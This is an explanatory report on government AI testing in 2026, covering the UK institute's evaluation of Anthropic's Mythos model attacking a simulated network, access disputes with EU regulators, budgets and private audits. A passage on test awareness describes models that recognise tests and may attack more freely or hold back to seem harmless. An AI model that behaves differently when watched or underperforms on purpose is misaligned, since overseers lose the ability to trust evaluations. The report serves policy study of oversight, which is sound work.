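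A small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise a model's chance of finishing a long task. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model would need a 96.3% success rate per step to finish three times in ten (0.963³² ≈ 0.30), and 98.4% to finish six times in ten. Real steps vary in difficulty, but this helps explain why models can seem to become able to carry out a whole attack suddenly.

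Even a 30% success rate could be very useful to a criminal. Someone who made five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵), provided nobody noticed a failure and blocked further attempts.

The simulated network had no active defenders and few of the tools that real companies use to detect intruders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but the institute could not say whether a well-defended network would withstand an attack.

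A minister couldn't have learned this by using a chatbot. Even if Anthropic had given her access to Mythos Preview, she would have needed a network to attack, an estimate of how long a human expert would take, and older models' results on the same task.

### What officials did with the results

On 15 April, two British ministers told businesses in an open letter that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model the institute had tested before, according to Reuters' *ECB to quiz bankers about risks of Anthropic's new AI model*. Sending that letter is the clearest decision that can be traced to the tests. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said "We've taken action based on our findings", but City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* gives no example of what the government did.

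The letter was only a warning, and ministers might have sent it without the institute. In the United States, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell had called in bank chiefs to discuss Mythos the week before. The institute's advice to businesses was also quite ordinary: install updates, control who has access, and keep good logs. But without the institute, British ministers would have had to rely largely on what Anthropic said about its own product.

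Companies can also use the institutes' test results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, but none that the US centre found.

In November 2026, the institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee: "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The directors added that they were highly uncertain about this, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

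Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20's agenda when Britain leads the group in 2027. The institute will also publish details of new international standards for other countries to discuss, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. These commitments go much further than a letter to businesses. But the directors' conclusion is partly a forecast, and testers may be wrong about next year's models even if they measure current ones well.

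The institute also has unusually direct access to Downing Street. In August 2025 the government made the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser. She was to split her time between the two jobs and report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025).

### Money, staff and legal powers

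The UK institute belongs to the government's science and technology department and has no power to regulate companies, but it has more money than its US counterpart. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the US centre's regular budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's, which implies a UK budget of about $80 million. In July, Transformer estimated that the UK institute had almost six times the US centre's funding and more than three times its staff. Its funding ratio is lower than AP's because it also counted a temporary loan that gives the US centre another $5 million a year.

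Neither government can match what AI companies pay. In 2025 the UK institute advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000 a year, including a special allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. In the United States, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House committee that he wants skilled people to join the centre for "tours of duty", and that this needs more money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a bill from Representative Obernolte would raise the centre's funding to $20 million a year, though Obernolte thinks it will need about $100 million.

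More money wouldn't give the US centre more influence. Transformer describes the centre's technical staff as among the best in Washington. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, which took them offline. The centre seems to have tested the model only days earlier, but its findings had little effect on the decision. Most of the people who shaped it were officials and business leaders with access to the president.

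The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started in April. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has also been running the centre. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments.

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. AP said in November that the centre's officials had been asked to report there informally. Supporters think the move could bring more attention and money. It might also solve the problem that arose in June, when the people making the decision could ignore the centre. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Outsiders can't check for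 this as long as the centre doesn't publish its results.

The centre's official duties can also conflict. Besides testing models, it has to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. If it found a serious danger in an American model, publishing the result could help a foreign government justify such regulation.

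The EU's AI Office has legal powers that the other two lack. Since August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself or through outside experts. It can also require access to a model, including its source code. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

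The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but most didn't test models, because the office also drafts guidelines and promotes the use of AI. That year the Commission sought outside contractors, for about €9 million, to help assess risks from the most powerful models. So even the EU, which can require tests, depends partly on outside contractors to run them.

### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April for a small group of organisations, mostly American companies, and European regulators spent months without access to it. Anthropic wanted the organisations to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before criminals had anything similar.

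| Date in 2026 | Body | Did it have access? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 7 April | UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Tested the model before its launch |
| Mid-April | European Central Bank (ECB) | No | Prepared to question banks about their defences |
| 29 April | Bundesbank, Germany's central bank | No | Urged the EU to ask Anthropic or the US government for access |
| 13 May | ECB | No | Told banks to fix even minor weaknesses quickly |
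| 10 September | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Yes, to Mythos 5 | Was testing the model |

In early June the UK government was the only body outside the United States known to have access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. Anthropic had also worked with the US government on testing and using the model in sensitive departments.

The institute had access to Mythos, but at the end of May British banks still couldn't use it to check their own systems. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic was willing to give them access but the process had become caught up with the US administration (Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*). The institute could tell ministers how dangerous the model was, but not which weaknesses the model would find in a particular bank's systems.

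Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, described the same problem in Germany. In Canepa's *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*, he said banks knew about the threat but couldn't test which vulnerabilities the model could find.

Frank Elderson, who helps to run the ECB's bank supervision, told banks, "Lack of access is not an excuse for inaction." His advice to fix weaknesses quickly was sensible and much like the UK institute's. But CNA's *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks* reports that large US banks with access to Mythos were already rushing to fix scores of specific weaknesses it had found. Regulators without the model could urge banks to act quickly but couldn't tell them which weaknesses to fix first.

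StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială* reported that the EU needed US government approval to access Mythos, and that the US at first opposed sharing the model with foreign governments. Negotiators also had to settle how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems while the agency used the model. OpenAI moved faster, confirming on 11 May that it would give the EU access to its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană cere acces la Inteligenţa Artificială avansată*.

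The EU got access to Anthropic's model three months after the company offered it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) identifies the model as Mythos 5. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 when the EU got access.

The AI Act was little help in the spring because the Commission's enforcement powers didn't start until August. Those powers apply to models that companies put on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a company keeps out of Europe.

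### What the tests can miss

The release of Mythos 5.1 also showed that the UK institute can't rely on getting access to new models. Anthropic released it without submitting it for testing, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The government answered that it still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*). But testing Astra doesn't show what Mythos 5.1 can do. If testing is voluntary, a company can withhold the model that officials most need to examine.

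The tests also become too easy. The UK's AI Security Institute tracks time horizons with a separate set of short hacking tasks. By May, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, although the testers had limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of its budget in the network attack. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without this limit, the testers couldn't calculate horizons for the best models. The testers are now building harder tests with active defenders.

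Some cybersecurity experts have told Reuters that fears of widespread hacking with Mythos were overstated. The network simulation can't settle whether they are right, since real companies have defenders. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the AI Security Institute also used frontier models to look for faulty settings in its own cloud system. That system is real, but finding faults for its owner is different from attacking a company that is trying to stop you.

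Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In a hacking test, a model might attack a fake network more freely because nobody would get hurt, or it might hold back to seem harmless, so the result could be distorted in either direction. Testers can reduce the problem by making simulations more realistic and reading the model's record of each step, but they can't be sure they have removed it.

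Reading the whole record of what an agent did matters for ordinary tasks too. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluations, told AP that if testers check only whether an agent booked the right flight, they can miss a huge mistake it made along the way. Reading the record takes far more staff time than marking a final answer, and the US centre has been losing staff. When experienced testers leave, the government also loses their knowledge of why past tests gave misleading results.

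### Paying outsiders to check

Several plans in 2026 would have given more of this work to private evaluators. In September, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. These evaluators could see internal models and incident records that a government tester might never hear about. But AP notes that the companies can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them.

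The White House accord of September has a similar weakness. The companies that signed it agreed to work with "independent auditors" to check whether their systems work as intended, according to *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (Hindustan Times). But the accord is voluntary, and by November the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House had also finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities.

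Illinois's SB 315 makes audits compulsory. California's approach includes a registry of auditors. The draft Great American AI Act would require auditors and have the US centre license and oversee them, although Transformer points out that developers wouldn't have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

Audits could make up for the government's shortage of staff, because private firms can pay staff more and developers would cover the cost. But an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Someone in government has to be able to recognise a weak audit, which a registry alone can't do. If officials stop testing models themselves, they may lose the ability to tell whether an auditor gave a model too few tokens or missed a sign of cheating.

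Something similar happened when the Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX. The agency had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, and key officials at the agency didn't know how powerful the software that pushed the plane's nose down had become. The agency had its own engineers and test pilots, but they couldn't question a design change they hadn't heard about.

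A government could use private auditors and still repeat some of their tests. If seven developers each had two audits a year, fully repeating one in ten of those 14 audits would mean checking only one or two a year, so a careless auditor could easily go unnoticed for years. It would be better to repeat a few tests from every audit, chosen after the auditor has reported. This looks feasible, since the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 on its small budget, although some evaluations take far more work than others.
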